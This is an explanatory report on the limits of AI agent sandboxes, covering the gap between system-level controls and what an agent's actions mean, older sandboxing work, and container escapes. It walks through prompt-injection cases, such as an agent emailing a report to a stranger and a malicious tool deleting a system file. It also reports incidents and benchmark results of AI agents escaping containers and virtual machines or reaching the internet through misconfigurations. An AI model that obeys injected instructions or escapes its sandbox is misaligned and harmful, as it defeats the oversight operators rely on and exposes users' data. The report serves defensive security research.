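# What Agent Sandboxes Cannot See: The Gap Between System-Level Controls and the Meaning of an Agent's Actions

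## What does a sandbox see when an agent acts?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Agents write and test code, search the web, manage calendars and send email, often for long periods without a person watching each step. A mistaken or manipulated agent can destroy files or leak private data, so developers often run agents inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Sandboxes work on technical events, such as a program opening a file or connecting to a server. But whether an action is harmful often depends on whose data it moves, who receives that data, and whether the user wanted this to happen.

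*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop. The software around the model, known as the harness or runtime, builds a list of messages from the user's request, stored context and descriptions of the available tools. The model reads this list and returns an output. If the output contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with certain arguments, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the list for the model to read next. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or reaches a step limit. Throughout, the model only produces requests, and other software carries them out, including any access to files or a network.

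### From tool call to network packet

When an agent calls a shell tool, the harness passes a line of text to the shell, which is an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written as text (Python is another). The shell runs some commands itself and starts a separate process, a running program with its own memory, for others. A process can calculate on its own, but to open a file, start another process or use the network, it must make a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. The kernel turns some of these requests into reads and writes of files and others into network packets.

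In security engineering, a reference monitor is the trusted component that permits or refuses each request according to a policy. The common controls on agents are all attempts to build one, but they differ considerably in what they inspect.

A command allowlist is a list of shell commands that the harness lets the agent run without asking. The harness checks the text of a command against this list before running it. Anthropic documents this kind of check for Claude Code, its coding agent, along with an operating-system sandbox that applies to the running process. The sandbox's restrictions therefore still apply when an approved command does more than its name suggests.

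At a lower level, Linux sandboxes usually filter system calls with seccomp, which runs a small filter program at each call. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* page explains that the filter receives the call's number and argument values but cannot follow a pointer into memory. When a program opens a file, the argument holds only the memory address of the file's name, so the filter can forbid opening files in general but cannot tell one file name from another. The same page warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and leaves policy on information flow to other mechanisms.

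A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system and the network, and it restricts them by which paths exist in that view, which of those are writable, and whether there is a route out. A virtual machine runs a second operating system with its own kernel, and the host handles only the traffic of the virtual hardware, such as disk blocks and packets. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* ranks the virtual machine as the strongest separation among its options, but warns that any arrangement with outbound network access can still leak whatever the agent can read.

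An egress allowlist is a list of network destinations that traffic from the sandbox may reach. In Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox enforces the list. The proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the host name the program supplies, and by default it does not decrypt TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic.

These limits are useful. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that found an unexpected path. The boundary works regardless of why the agent acted, so it helps little when the agent's reason determines whether the action was acceptable.

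### One email, two recipients

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the quarterly report to the user's accountant. In one case, the agent does so. In another, the agent reads a web page with hidden text that tells it to send the report to a stranger, and it obeys. The second case is an example of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker's text is in the task description, from indirect injection, where it arrives through a tool's output, as the hidden text does here.

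Both times the agent takes the same two steps. It writes the message to a draft file, with the recipient's address at the top. Then it runs a mail program that reads the draft, attaches the report and sends both to the user's mail service over an encrypted connection. The two addresses have the same number of characters, so the messages are also the same size.

| Layer | What a typical control there records | Accountant or stranger? |
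| :- | :- | :- |
| Tool calls | Names and arguments, including the text of the draft | Different addresses |
| Command string | The name of the mail program and the path of the draft | Identical |
| Process | The program, its arguments and its parent process | Identical |
| System call filter | Call numbers and argument values, without the memory they point to | No meaningful difference |
| File permissions | Paths, and whether the access is a read or a write | Identical |
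| Network | Host name, port and amount of data | Identical |

The two cases are already indistinguishable in the command string. The agent wrote the address into the draft one step earlier, so a check that keeps the whole history of tool calls has it, but a check that reads only the send command does not. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) makes a similar comparison between a guard that inspects tool calls and a sandbox that constrains their execution. For a web request, the guard has the name of the service and the body of the message, while the sandbox has only the destination of the connection. The paper cautions that the body is available to the guard even when the guard's rule ignores it.

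The address alone doesn't show that its owner is the user's accountant either, so somebody has to supply that fact. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example of an email assistant whose first policy forbids sending personal information to anyone not on an approved list. A program can check whether a recipient is on the list, but deciding whether a message contains personal information requires a judge that sometimes makes mistakes.

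How far down the system the cases can be told apart also depends on the monitoring tool. A tracer with enough privileges can find the address in a process's memory. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025) attaches probes to the encryption library inside the agent's process to read its exchanges with the language model before encryption or after decryption. The same technique could expose the contents of the email, as could a proxy that decrypts traffic. These methods all recover the address, but not its relation to the user.

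A sandbox can also miss the event entirely. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's file tools run outside it, and so do MCP servers, which are programs that offer extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. If a local MCP server sent the report, the sandbox would record nothing in either case.

### Same record, same decision

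Let *a* be an action together with the history before it, and let *f*(*a*) be the events that a given layer observes. A monitor at that layer applies some rule *m* to those events, so its decision on *a* is *m*(*f*(*a*)). If *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), then *m*(*f*(*a*)) = *m*(*f*(*b*)), so the monitor cannot enforce a policy that allows one and forbids the other. This holds for any rule *m*, even if the monitor is a very capable language model given the same records.

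*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) states the idea for whole sequences of events, or traces. A policy defines a set of permitted traces. The set is observable if any two traces that produce the same observations are either both permitted or both forbidden. A monitor enforces the policy if it is sound, meaning that everything it lets through is permitted, and transparent, meaning that it leaves permitted traces unchanged. Suppose a permitted trace and a forbidden one produce the same observations. A transparent monitor passes every event of the permitted trace. Because its decisions depend only on observations, it also passes every event of the forbidden trace, so it isn't sound. No monitor can therefore enforce a policy that permits one of these traces and forbids the other.

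David and colleagues' full theorem goes further and equates the enforceable policies with those that are observable and whose violations always show up after finitely many events. They checked it in the proof assistant Lean, but it is a schema that assumes both directions of the equivalence, and somebody has to prove these for each monitor. They say their own monitor does not observe message contents or the intent behind actions. They also note that kernel hooks do not expose the method of an encrypted web request. A rule that an agent may fetch pages but not submit forms therefore needs a check somewhere above the encryption.

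Might a monitor do better by guessing? Suppose it blocks the shared observation with probability *p*. Then it wrongly blocks the accountant's email with probability *p* and misses the stranger's with probability 1 − *p*, and the two error rates always add up to one. A guard that stops nine in ten emails to the stranger stops nine in ten to the accountant. Ray proves the general form for observations that overlap without being equal. For each tolerated rate of misses there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and no rule, ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can get below it. Finer information never raises that minimum, and it lowers it only where the extra detail helps to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. (The result covers single decisions, and it assumes that the monitor's own blocking does not change what it observes.)

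Singh and Srinivasa's experiments match the argument's prediction. They gave a coding agent small tasks, some of which required it to upload a status report, and planted instructions to send a secret to the same service. A sandbox with no network route stopped every observed harm, but it also stopped the legitimate uploads, and success on harmless tasks fell to 6 of 8 runs in a pilot and 12 of 24 in a larger set. When software on the host delivered requests to the approved service on the agent's behalf, both the reports and the secrets got through. The study used one model and tasks the researchers wrote themselves, so we can infer little about other agents from its rates, but the choice between blocking both kinds of upload and delivering both does not depend on the model.

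### A harmless call with a harmful effect

Checks at the top, where the address is, are not enough either, because a tool call does not determine its effects. These depend on the scripts it runs, the arguments it passes on and the state of the machine. In the email example, the command string names a mail program and a draft, and anyone who can alter either can change what the same command does.

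Joos and Pradel built an attack of this sort. They gave an agent a tool for checking that a patch, a file of code changes, is well formed. The tool checked the patch but also silently deleted a system file that holds the password hashes and administrator lists of user groups. The record of tool calls showed a sensible request and the expected answer. Two defences that judged only the agent's prompts and tool calls let the call through, so the deletion went ahead. A third defence, also limited to tool calls, avoided the attack only because it refused 31 of the agent's 39 harmless calls, and the agent never reached the malicious tool. The argument about *f* applies here too, with the tool-call record as the observation and the deleted file as the difference it leaves out.

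This can happen without a malicious tool. Running a project's tests is ordinary work, and its effects are whatever the project's code does. *Agent-Warden* (2026) lists the usual blind spots of application-level logs: scripts the agent generates on the fly, compiled programs, and uninstrumented child processes. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) contrasts system calls with tools. The system call that opens a file takes a path, flags and a mode, and a published standard specifies its side effects. A tool has a description in ordinary language and undeclared side effects.

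Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to tidy up some code but obeys an injected instruction and plants a backdoor. A monitor in the application logs a successful call to run a script, while a monitor in the system logs a shell process writing to a file. Upper layers record more of an action's purpose and lower layers more of its effect, but neither log alone shows that the file write has nothing to do with tidying the code.

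### The semantic gap

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, gives the name "semantic gap" to the difference between the level at which someone states a policy and the level at which a system can enforce it. (Zheng and colleagues use the same phrase for the distance between an agent's intent and its low-level actions, which is a close relative.)

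Ordinary computers also have this gap, and they handle it by having each layer enforce the rules it can express. The position paper gives the example of a web browser. The kernel can restrict which files and directories the browser may write to, but its rules can't refer to cookies, the small pieces of data that websites use to recognise visitors. The browser has the context to decide which cookies go to which site, so it enforces those rules instead.

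Agents have no such layers. They turn plain-language instructions directly into low-level actions, using tools that range from single commands to whole interpreters and web services. Agents also differ from phone apps. On Android, the makers of the system define a set of permissions, the developer of an app with a fixed purpose selects from them, and the user approves the selection. With an agent, there is no app and so no app developer to make that selection. The user states a task, the task changes along the way, and nobody has listed in advance the resources it needs. Policies such as "do not share sensitive data" use words whose meaning depends on context, and formal policy languages have no predicates for those words.

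*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to an older one in network security. A firewall that filters packets by address cannot detect SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a web form, because each packet is valid. Similarly, an injected instruction in a tool's output is well-formed data and violates no rule about system calls. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) describes the same problem in security testing, where an agent may be allowed to attack a simulated target but not to use the identical attack on a real service. Both are reachable over the network, so a written scope that names only the simulated target constrains nothing until someone translates it into routes, identities and permissions.

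The gap also makes two classic principles of computer security hard to apply to agents. Complete mediation requires that every security-relevant request pass the reference monitor, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) stresses that this means every attempt, not just the first. The kernel is well placed to do this for files and network connections, since an ordinary process can't open either without it, but it is badly placed to tell whether an email is going to the accountant or the stranger. The harness has the address and the user's request, but it loses track of a script once the script starts. Least privilege, the principle that a component should hold only the permissions its task requires, fails because no available permission is small enough. The task requires permission to send one report to one person, but the narrowest permission an egress allowlist can grant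 is a connection to the mail service, which lets the agent email anyone.

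## What did earlier work on system call filters and virtual machines find?

Security researchers were confining untrusted programs long before agents existed, and they found the same mismatch between the rules people want to enforce and the events a monitor can observe. In the mid-1990s, these programs were mostly document viewers, such as ghostscript, a separate helper application that web browsers used to display downloaded PostScript files. PostScript is a full programming language, and older versions of ghostscript let a malicious document start processes and read or write the user's files.

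### Janus

Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996), in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, responded with Janus, a program that intercepts a viewer's system calls and decides which to allow. They found that none of the existing protections fitted. Unix access control keeps users away from each other's files, but it doesn't stop a user's own viewer from attacking that user's files. A packet-filtering firewall can't tell one kind of web traffic from another, and a proxy would have to understand every file format. They chose to filter system calls because a program that can't use the operating system freely can do little harm, whatever it does in its own memory.

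Janus runs as a separate process and uses a debugging facility in Solaris, a version of Unix. When the viewer makes a system call that Janus monitors, the operating system suspends the viewer and wakes Janus. Janus reads the call and its arguments, including any file name in the viewer's memory, then lets the call proceed or makes it fail. If the viewer starts another process, Janus traces that too.

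The policy is a configuration file that loads small modules, each covering one kind of resource. One module takes patterns of file paths that the program may read or write, and another takes the hosts and ports it may connect to. For each call, a module returns "allow", "deny" or "no comment". Later lines normally override earlier ones, so an administrator can write a general rule first and the exceptions below it. A call fails unless a module explicitly allows it.

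The sample policy gave a viewer one directory to work in, read access to shared libraries and a few configuration files, and no network connection except to the display. But X11, the system that draws windows on Unix, gave every connected program full access to all the others. Allowing the viewer to connect gave it far too much access, and no rule about system calls could narrow it, so Goldberg and colleagues put a proxy that could interpret X11 between the viewer and the real display.

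With that in place, all five viewers they tried worked normally, and the two they timed showed no significant slowdown. They warned that the method suited programs that need few privileges, and that a web browser would be harder to confine because it needs broad network access. A document viewer is easy to confine because it doesn't need most of the user's files. A short list of paths therefore comes close to what the user wants, and Janus never has to determine whether the user would have approved of a particular write.

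### Checking in one place, acting in another

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes what went wrong over several rewrites of Janus. By then, a Linux kernel module intercepted system calls, but an ordinary program outside the kernel still decided which to allow, and much of the trouble came from this separation.

Some of the errors arose because the monitor kept its own copy of facts that the kernel already held. To apply rules about network connections, Janus inferred each connection's type from earlier calls. It did not account for one way a process can change what a connection's number refers to, so its record could become outdated and it could approve a connection that the policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and other people reviewed it, but nobody noticed the error for several years.

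File names caused similar trouble. A file can have many names, and what a name refers to can depend on which process uses it. Janus resolved names with its own code, which got some cases wrong. Both repairs relied on the kernel to supply the state and to resolve the name on behalf of the monitored process.

A monitor can also guard the obvious route to a resource and miss others. When a program crashes, for instance, the kernel may save a copy of its memory to disk, which creates a file even though the program never asked to open one. Processes can also pass each other files that are already open, and a system service may fetch something for a process that could not fetch it alone. Garfinkel considers two confined processes, one with sensitive data but no network access and the other with network access but no sensitive data. Together they can leak the data while each stays within its own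 policy. This is close to the confinement problem, the problem of stopping a program from passing on information it is allowed to hold.

Monitors are also vulnerable to race conditions, in which something changes between the check and the use. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file, may point somewhere new by the time the kernel follows it. The memory that holds a file name may also change before the kernel reads it. In either case, the kernel carries out a request that the monitor never approved. Copying the arguments into kernel memory before the check solves the memory problem. Races in the file system are harder to prevent because many processes share it and can change it at any moment. Garfinkel describes three increasingly strict attempts to make links safe by forbidding certain operations, but none makes them completely safe.

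A sandbox can do harm even when it correctly refuses a system call. Some programs start with high privileges and then make a system call to drop them. Many of these programs never check whether the call succeeded, so if the sandbox blocks it, they keep running with more privileges than their developers intended.

### What later kernels fixed

MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the Janus papers, attributes these difficulties to system calls not containing all the information needed to judge them. A relative path can refer to a different file in each working directory, and a file descriptor can't be interpreted without the table that maps it to a file. The kernel has both the directory and the table, so later designs moved the check there.

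Garfinkel had pointed to one such design, the Linux Security Module framework, which provides hooks inside the kernel where developers can attach access rules. AppArmor, which restricts programs by profile, uses these hooks. Linux also added a newer call for opening files, with an option that makes the kernel refuse any path containing a symbolic link. The kernel applies the option as it follows the path, so there is no gap between check and use.

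Seccomp took almost the opposite approach and gave the filter less information. Because the filter can't follow pointers, its decision never depends on memory that another thread could change after the check. The Linux kernel documentation presents this as protection against the races that were common in earlier interception tools. So the filter's inability to read file names, described in the previous section, is partly deliberate. Seccomp can also pass a call to an ordinary program for a decision, which makes those races possible again. The documentation tells developers to copy all the arguments they need out of the process's memory before deciding anything.

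Moving the check into the kernel helped less with indirect paths. Kernel hooks cover more of the routes to a file, but they don't stop two processes from cooperating when each does only what it is permitted to do.

### Files from disk blocks

*When virtual is better than real* (Chen and Noble, 2001) proposed running the operating system and most applications inside a virtual machine, with security services such as logging and intrusion detection in the software layer underneath. An intruder who takes over an operating system can switch off its logs, but can't reach a log kept outside the virtual machine. The layer underneath is also much smaller than an operating system, so it is likely to have fewer flaws.

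The drawback is that this layer handles memory, disk blocks, interrupts and network packets, not the files, processes and users that the operating system builds from them. A detector inside the operating system can record that one user has changed another user's file, but a detector beneath it can record only that some disk blocks have changed. Identifying the file requires working backwards from those blocks, using knowledge of how the file system arranges its data. Chen and Noble called this the semantic gap, a term researchers now also use for agents.

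Rebuilding the missing information is often possible because many operating systems share basic structures, such as address spaces, network protocols and disk formats. But this depends on the operating system behaving as expected. If an intruder has modified the system, rebuilding the information becomes much harder and may fail.

Chen and Noble proposed saving the machine's starting state and then logging every input that it could not reproduce by itself, such as incoming packets and the exact timing of interrupts. An investigator could then replay everything the machine did. Such a log is complete in principle, but an investigator who wants to know which network connection led to a change in the password file still has to translate low-level events into files and connections. Translation also cannot recover a fact that was never on the machine, such as which address in the email example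 belongs to the accountant.

A complete record of system calls isn't enough to tell whether the behaviour behind it was harmful. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that harmful behaviour can resemble a program's normal sequence of calls closely enough to escape detection.

### The confused deputy

In all these cases, the monitor lacked a fact about the action. By contrast, *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure in which the operating system had the right file name and applied its rule correctly, but still allowed harm.

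The story comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler collected statistics about how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in its own system directory, so the administrators gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One day a user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

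The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy explains that a special check in the compiler would not have been a good repair, because the billing file was not the only sensitive file in the directory and some users could have legitimate reasons to send output to that directory. The underlying problem was that the compiler held authority from both the user who ran it and the administrators who installed it, and had no way to indicate to the operating system which authority it was using for a given request.

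Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The administrators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply, so the mistake could not arise.

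*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a confused deputy "in the original sense". An agent that emails the quarterly report to a stranger uses the user's permission on the stranger's behalf. Hardy's remedy would work here only if the agent held a capability to email the accountant alone, rather than one for the whole mail service.

The right authority is also harder to assign for an agent than for the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which file name was built in and which came from the user, so they could have attached the right authority to each. A language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stretch of text, with no reliable boundary between them, and its tool calls aren't labelled with the sentence that prompted them.

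### Programs with one job

Much of the older work still applies to agents. Li and colleagues took 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating system textbooks and looked for their counterparts in agents. They found 11 that work in essentially the same way and no counterpart for 65, most of which are protections. Most of these findings come from reading documentation and reasoning about the design, and their experiments covered 25 of the mechanisms. Garfinkel's problems also recur in agents. An agent may read a file, work on something else and then save an edit that assumes the file hasn't changed, which is the race between check and use over a longer period. Access checks are often built into individual tools, so a second tool can give an agent indirect access to what the first one guards.

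The comparison with an operating system does not hold for programs. Pirch and colleagues match an agent's tools to system calls, its runtime to the kernel, and its skills to programs. But a skill is usually a written description of how to do something and doesn't fix a sequence of actions. The same skill can produce different tool calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else the agent has read.

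Earlier monitors mostly relied on an administrator knowing what a program was for. An administrator could write one Janus policy for a PostScript viewer and use it for every document the viewer opened. Acharya and Raje's *MAPbox* called Janus a document viewer sandbox and tried to make confinement more flexible by classifying applications by behaviour. That helps with a mail reader or a compiler, but an agent may act as both within an hour.

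*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A user asks an agent in a web browser to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue, write in its comment box and do nothing else on the site. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The earlier policy is wrong for this task, because the agent needs to read the discussion and has no reason to comment.

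One option is to clear the agent's memory of the conversation and derive a new policy from the new request alone. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, but the agent loses what it learned during the first task. If the agent keeps that context, the system has to work out the new permissions while the model can still read text that strangers wrote on the issue page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that even if the system enforces the resulting policy perfectly, nobody yet has a general way to verify that the policy matches what the user meant.

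## How do container escapes differ from harmful actions inside a container?

Even a policy that matches what the user meant helps only if the sandbox enforces it, and sandboxes sometimes fail to. In a container escape, code inside a container gets past its isolation and gains access to other containers or to the host, the machine that runs them. Emailing the quarterly report to a stranger is a different kind of failure, because it can happen while the container works as its developers intended. Better isolation therefore does very little to prevent that email, though it helps a good deal against escapes.

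### How a Linux container isolates

A program called a container runtime creates a container by having the Linux kernel set up several restrictions and then starting the first process under them.

Namespaces determine what a process can refer to. The kernel keeps a separate table of mounted directories, process numbers and network interfaces for each namespace, so a host directory that nobody has mounted in the container has no path there. Control groups limit the total memory and processor time the processes can use, which stops a runaway program from starving the rest of the machine, but they don't keep data secret. Capabilities divide the powers of root, the Unix administrator account, into separate permissions, such as loading new code into the kernel. A process can be root inside a container and still lack most of them. A seccomp filter blocks system calls that the container should not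 need.

All of these checks happen inside one kernel, which the container shares with the host and every other container on the machine. When the filter allows a system call, that kernel carries it out with full power over the machine. One bug in kernel code that the container can reach may therefore undo all the restrictions.

gVisor puts another layer in between. It is a program that implements much of the Linux system call interface itself, outside the host's kernel. It answers most of the container's calls on its own and makes a smaller range of calls to the host, so a bug in a rarely used part of the host's kernel is harder to reach. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, note that large hosting companies typically use gVisor or small virtual machines, while much open-source agent software relies on standard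 containers from Docker, a popular container system, because they are faster and more compatible.

A virtual machine adds more isolation because it has its own kernel. *SideKernel* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents built on a microVM, a virtual machine with most of the usual virtual hardware removed. To reach the host, an agent that takes over the guest kernel must also defeat the virtual machine monitor, the program that supplies the virtual hardware. The paper calls the host's kernel unreachable, which is a little too strong for Linux hosts, where the kernel often does part of the monitor's work. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a kernel flaw that exposed host memory to guests in a commercial provider's live sandboxes, although researchers ran code on the host only in the laboratory.

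### Flaws and their patches

Kernel flaws are the most direct threat to a container. A well-known example is Dirty COW, a race condition in how Linux copies memory, disclosed in October 2016. The kernel's developers fixed it in version 4.4.26 for the 4.4 branch, one of those then in use.

In a more recent case, AI agents on OpenAI's own systems used a published kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, to act outside a container and gain root access to the host machine on 19 July 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (2026). This was separate from the break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out the same month at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used and recommended patching it by 30 August.

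There are probably many more. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user become root, and built working exploits for them at about $1,280 each. Some of these may not allow an escape from a container, because the container's filter and reduced capabilities block access to some kernel code.

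Other escapes start with the runtime, usually runc, which needs high privileges on the host to set up a container. Ubuntu's *runC / docker.io privileged container escape (CVE-2019-5736)* (2019) lists four widely used container tools, including Docker, that run runc by default, so one mistake in it affects many systems. The notice, published on 11 February, describes a flaw that could give a malicious container root access to the host. Red Hat's *RHSA 2019:0303* attributes the flaw to how runc handled file descriptors, the numbers that refer to open files, and provides an updated version of runc.

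On 31 January 2024, Sarai's advisory *runc* (2024) announced another serious flaw in the same area, in which runc leaked one of its own file descriptors. The patches closed the leak and added protection against similar ones, and INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists version 1.1.12 as the fixed release.

Three more high-severity flaws followed in November 2025. All three let a container bypass runc's limits on writing to the special files through which Linux exposes processes and kernel settings, according to the release notes for the repaired version, runc 1.3.3. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, had warned subscribers to a security mailing list on 16 October, almost three weeks before the public notice. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces one of the flaws to an incomplete fix for a 2019 vulnerability. The other two involved symbolic links, which had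 already caused many problems for Janus.

In each of these cases, the rule correctly denied the container access to the host, but a bug let the container reach it anyway.

### When the settings are wrong

A patch can't help if the owner of a container gave it too much power. A "privileged" container, for example, keeps all of root's capabilities and can access the host's devices. Another common mistake is to leave Docker's management interface reachable from inside a container. Docker normally runs as root and starts new containers on request, so anyone who can send it requests effectively controls the host. The kernel allows the connection because the settings permit it, and Docker handles the requests as designed. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy, because Docker uses its own authority on behalf of a container that lacks it.

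Agents have already exploited such errors. Marchand and colleagues describe a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model found a Docker interface that the testers had exposed by mistake and used it to read protected files. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit of Anthropic's security tests that found three incidents, across six runs, in which routing errors let Claude models reach the public internet. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that the Hugging Face cluster the agents entered had no policy against privileged containers.

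Marchand and colleagues count these misconfigurations as escapes, correctly by the usual definition, because the code reaches somewhere the isolation should have kept it out of. But in these cases the system still enforces the rules it was configured with, as it does when the agent emails the stranger.

| Failure | Did the operator mean the boundary to allow it? | Do the settings allow it? | Repair |
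| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Escape through a software flaw | No | No | Patch the software or add another layer of isolation |
| Escape through misconfiguration | No | Yes | Correct the settings |
| Harmful action inside the container | Yes | Yes | Check the action against the user's task |

The answers in the last row reflect that the operator meant the container to allow connections to the mail service, even though nobody wants an agent to email company reports to strangers. An administrator can fix a misconfigured container by removing a capability or a path, but no such setting can distinguish an email to the accountant from an email to a stranger.

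The last two rows are sometimes hard to tell apart. For example, an egress allowlist might include a website that today's task doesn't require. That is arguably a misconfiguration, but nobody can recognise it as one without knowing the task.

### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well agents can escape containers. Each test runs a container inside a virtual machine. The researchers place a file with a secret string, the "flag", in the virtual machine's file system, where no process in the container should be able to read it. An agent succeeds if it submits the exact string. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known vulnerabilities, so the escape does no damage.

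The agent starts with a network connection and a shell in the container, in most scenarios with root privileges. It is told that it is working for an ethical security company and that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness the container has. Nobody monitors the attempt or tries to stop it. The benchmark does not cover escapes from the virtual machine itself.

All 18 scenarios are built on weaknesses with a public exploit. Four involve Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, eight involve the runtime and its settings, and six involve the kernel. A security expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 based on how long it would take an experienced professional. Two other experts' independent ratings mostly agreed to within one point.

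The original study tested nine models and gave each five attempts per scenario. Their overall success rates ranged from 10% for GPT-5-nano to 52% for Claude Opus 4.5. Within two months, newer models had done so much better that the researchers added the new results to the paper. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5, from the original group, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026.

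| Difficulty | Scenarios | Typical weakness | GPT-5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 3 | Obvious misconfiguration | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | Well-known techniques | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | Specific knowledge or several steps | 41% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | Complex published flaws that require research | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | Kernel exploits and sophisticated runtime flaws | 0% | 87% |
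| All | 18 | | 49% | 84% |

Mythos Preview succeeded at least once in every scenario, and the other three newer models named in the paper succeeded in 64% to 68% of attempts. Part of the improvement comes from a larger budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), which was 2.5 million per attempt for the original models and 100 million for the newer ones. Among the original models, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Mythos Preview also did better at level 5 than at level 4, so the scenarios that take a human expert longest aren't always the hardest for a model, although level 4 has only two scenarios and ten attempts.

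Many of the original attempts cost about $1 each, so an attacker could afford many. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the agent broke the sandbox while trying to get out, leaving it unresponsive. The researchers count these as failures because a crash in a real system would attract attention and cut the agent off. Some low scores may reflect reluctance more than inability. GPT-5.2 scored 27%, below the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it gave up before using its budget.

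These figures measure what a model can do when told to escape from a container with a planted weakness. They don't measure how likely an agent is to attempt an escape during ordinary work, or to succeed against a well-maintained system. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which summarizes the first results, notes that every successful escape used a vulnerability that was already public.

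The researchers accidentally left openings in their own benchmark. During development, models twice reached the virtual machine by using default login credentials instead of the intended weakness, and twice exploited a different kernel flaw from the one being tested. The team replaced the default keys, disabled password logins and closed the extra kernel routes. If people who specialize in building escape tests make such mistakes, developers who set up a container in a hurry probably will too.

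### What stronger isolation changes

Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a virtual machine as a bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. Careful configuration also makes a large difference. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) reports tests in which agents escaped from misconfigured containers but never from hardened runc or gVisor containers. Escape, a security company, sponsored the article and one of its scientists wrote it, but the result is consistent with the benchmark's, where the easiest scenarios are all misconfigurations.

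Agents can also escape from virtual machines. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, describes asking GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine on a developer's computer. Dinaburg counts three escapes. The agent first used a recently published flaw in the host's kernel, but this attempt froze the host before it could finish. After an update, the agent combined two flaws that had been fixed, but whose fixes had not yet reached the computer's software packages. Dinaburg then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, and over about 12 hours the agent found a way to escape that used several previously unknown flaws.

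The host was an easier target than many because it ran an older version of its operating system, with protections against processor flaws switched off. The agent also ran on the host, with access to the virtual machine. However, AppArmor stopped one of the routes the agent tried. Dinaburg concludes that people can no longer assume a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. Still, the last escape took hours of work and a chain of new flaws, whereas a privileged container already gives an agent a way out.

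Isolation also limits the damage from some harmful actions that break no rule. When the malicious tool in Joos and Pradel's experiment deletes a system file, the damage is slight if the user was about to discard the machine anyway. But many tasks require the agent to change something outside the sandbox, such as a mailbox, a database or a shared code project. Harmful changes then go through the same access as the useful work, however secure the virtual machine is.

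Researchers test for harmful actions inside a container separately from escapes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, contrasts SandboxEscapeBench with RedCode, which tests whether agents will run or write risky code. Across more than 4,000 test cases and 19 models, agents refused risky operating-system actions more readily than they refused code with subtle bugs. An agent can add such code to a shared project without escaping its container, using the access its user gave it.

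## Why do command allowlists approve commands that do forbidden things?

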